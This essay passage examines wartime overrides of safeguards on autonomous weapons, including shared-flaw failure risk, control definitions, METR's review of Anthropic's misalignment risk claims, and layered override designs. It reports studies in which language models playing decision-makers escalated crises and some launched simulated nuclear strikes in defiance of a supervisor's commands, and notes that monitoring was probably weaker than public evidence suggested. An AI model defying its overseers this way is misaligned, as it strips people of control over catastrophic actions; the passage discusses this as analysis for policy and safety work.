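Some experts argue that AI makes weapons safer, Kramer reports, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. An autonomous drone might save civilian lives if the realistic alternative is a barrage of shells, but probably not if it is a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

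A government in a desperate war would probably remove the limits that hurt its chances in battle and keep those that helped it fight. The requirement for human approval is most at risk for long-range weapons that lose contact and for defences that must react within seconds. Testing is at risk for almost every weapon, because it causes delay and its benefits are hard to see. Limits that mainly protect the other side's civilians are the most at risk, because few of the people who could keep them would suffer if they were removed.

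### Where the comparison with battle short fails

The battle short is the most favourable precedent for removing limits in combat. When a crew runs a gun motor hot, the likely harm is one burnt-out motor, and engineers understand how motors burn out. An AI system can fail in a less familiar way, because many weapons may run copies of the same software and could share a fault.

An invented example shows why copies matter. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. The faults could be separate, like worn parts, or all the drones could share a single flaw that conditions that day have a 1 per cent chance of triggering.

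| | Separate faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistaken attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no mistaken attacks | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 drones attack wrongly | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The expected harm, p × H, is the same in both columns. But with separate faults, the commander almost always sees a few mistakes and can respond. With a shared flaw, the drones usually perform perfectly, so the commander gains confidence in them until they all fail together. Real systems fall between these two cases, since drones in different places receive different inputs.

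The person who removes the limit may also not know what the danger is. Designers of a battle short must identify in advance which faults it may safely bypass. Nobody can list them all for a neural network, because it learns its rules from examples and its developers cannot fully predict which inputs will cause errors. A generator's crew can see which fault lamp is lit, whereas an AI system can be wrong with high confidence and no warning.

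*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This usually requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An officer who launches a drone without a link has set its goal but can no longer sense or intervene. The officer might still be in control by this definition if the drone reliably does what the officer wanted. The case for cutting the link therefore depends on the drone's reliability, and an officer who has also waived the tests has little means of judging it.

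### What limited capability protects against today

The danger an override adds also depends on what the AI system could do without the limit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that misalignment was one of the threats in a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an evaluation group, had studied this risk at four leading developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

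Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

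METR was judging Anthropic's models, not military systems. If its judgement also holds for the models that armed forces use, removing those models' safeguards now would add little to the risk of catastrophe from an AI system with harmful aims of its own. That is a point in favour of wartime overrides, but it does not apply to ordinary mistakes, because a targeting model without harmful aims can still confuse a bus with an army truck. The argument will also weaken as models become more capable, and an armed force used to removing limits from weak models may keep doing so with strong ones.

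In the same review, METR concluded from examples withheld from the public that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested. An officer might waive a test, trusting monitoring to catch any problem, much as the weapons boards on Forrestal relied on a safety pin that did not work.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. In one experiment, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Those models are now old and the crises were invented, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would behave in a real crisis, but they show what testers should look for before a model advises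 a real commander.

### Overrides that do less damage

A safer override would remove one limit and leave the rest in place. A warship facing a swarm of drones might let its software fire on uncrewed aircraft within 5 kilometres without human approval, but still require approval for crewed aircraft, boats and people. This would resemble battle short on the radar generator, which disables the thermal cut-out but keeps the overload protection. The weakness is that the software must distinguish drones from crewed aircraft, which is the judgement it is most likely to get wrong.

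A time limit would prevent a temporary override from becoming permanent. The override might end after 30 minutes unless an officer renewed it, which would make someone consider whether it was still necessary. A drone without a communications link needs an onboard timer that disarms the weapon when it runs out. The safeguards might come back on during an attack, so officers would need a warning beforehand.

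Logging helps investigators find out who made a bad decision and what followed, though it cannot stop the decision. Designers need to store the record away from the weapon, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log. Armies might also resist keeping detailed records on board, since Ukrainian experts learned a great deal from the Molniya's unencrypted computer.

Requiring two people to agree protects against one person's panic or misjudgement if they have separate information. Two officers watching the same screen can make the same mistake, as four men in one launch control centre at Malmstrom might have done. The second person should therefore be outside the unit, but jamming may cut them off too, and 90 seconds is too short for a discussion. For the fastest threats, two people could agree in advance on the exact conditions in which the override may start.

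All these measures depend on a government wanting to limit itself. A ban with no wartime exception, like the proposed US ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, is safer where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible. Gisel wants countries to prohibit certain categories of autonomous weapon and restrict others. But US and Russian diplomats stripped a proposed UN treaty of its power in September 2026, according to Gault, and the UN had to start a new initiative in October. A legislature can also repeal a domestic ban, and a leader may ignore one.

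An international ban would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured the neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight. Missing antennas gave investigators in Zaporizhzhia a physical clue, but a drone with an antenna may still be able to attack without instructions.

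Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their military AI to reduce mistrust. Controlling the hardware would also be difficult, because the computers in the Molniya drones cost a few hundred dollars each and Nvidia says it cannot track them once they reach resellers.
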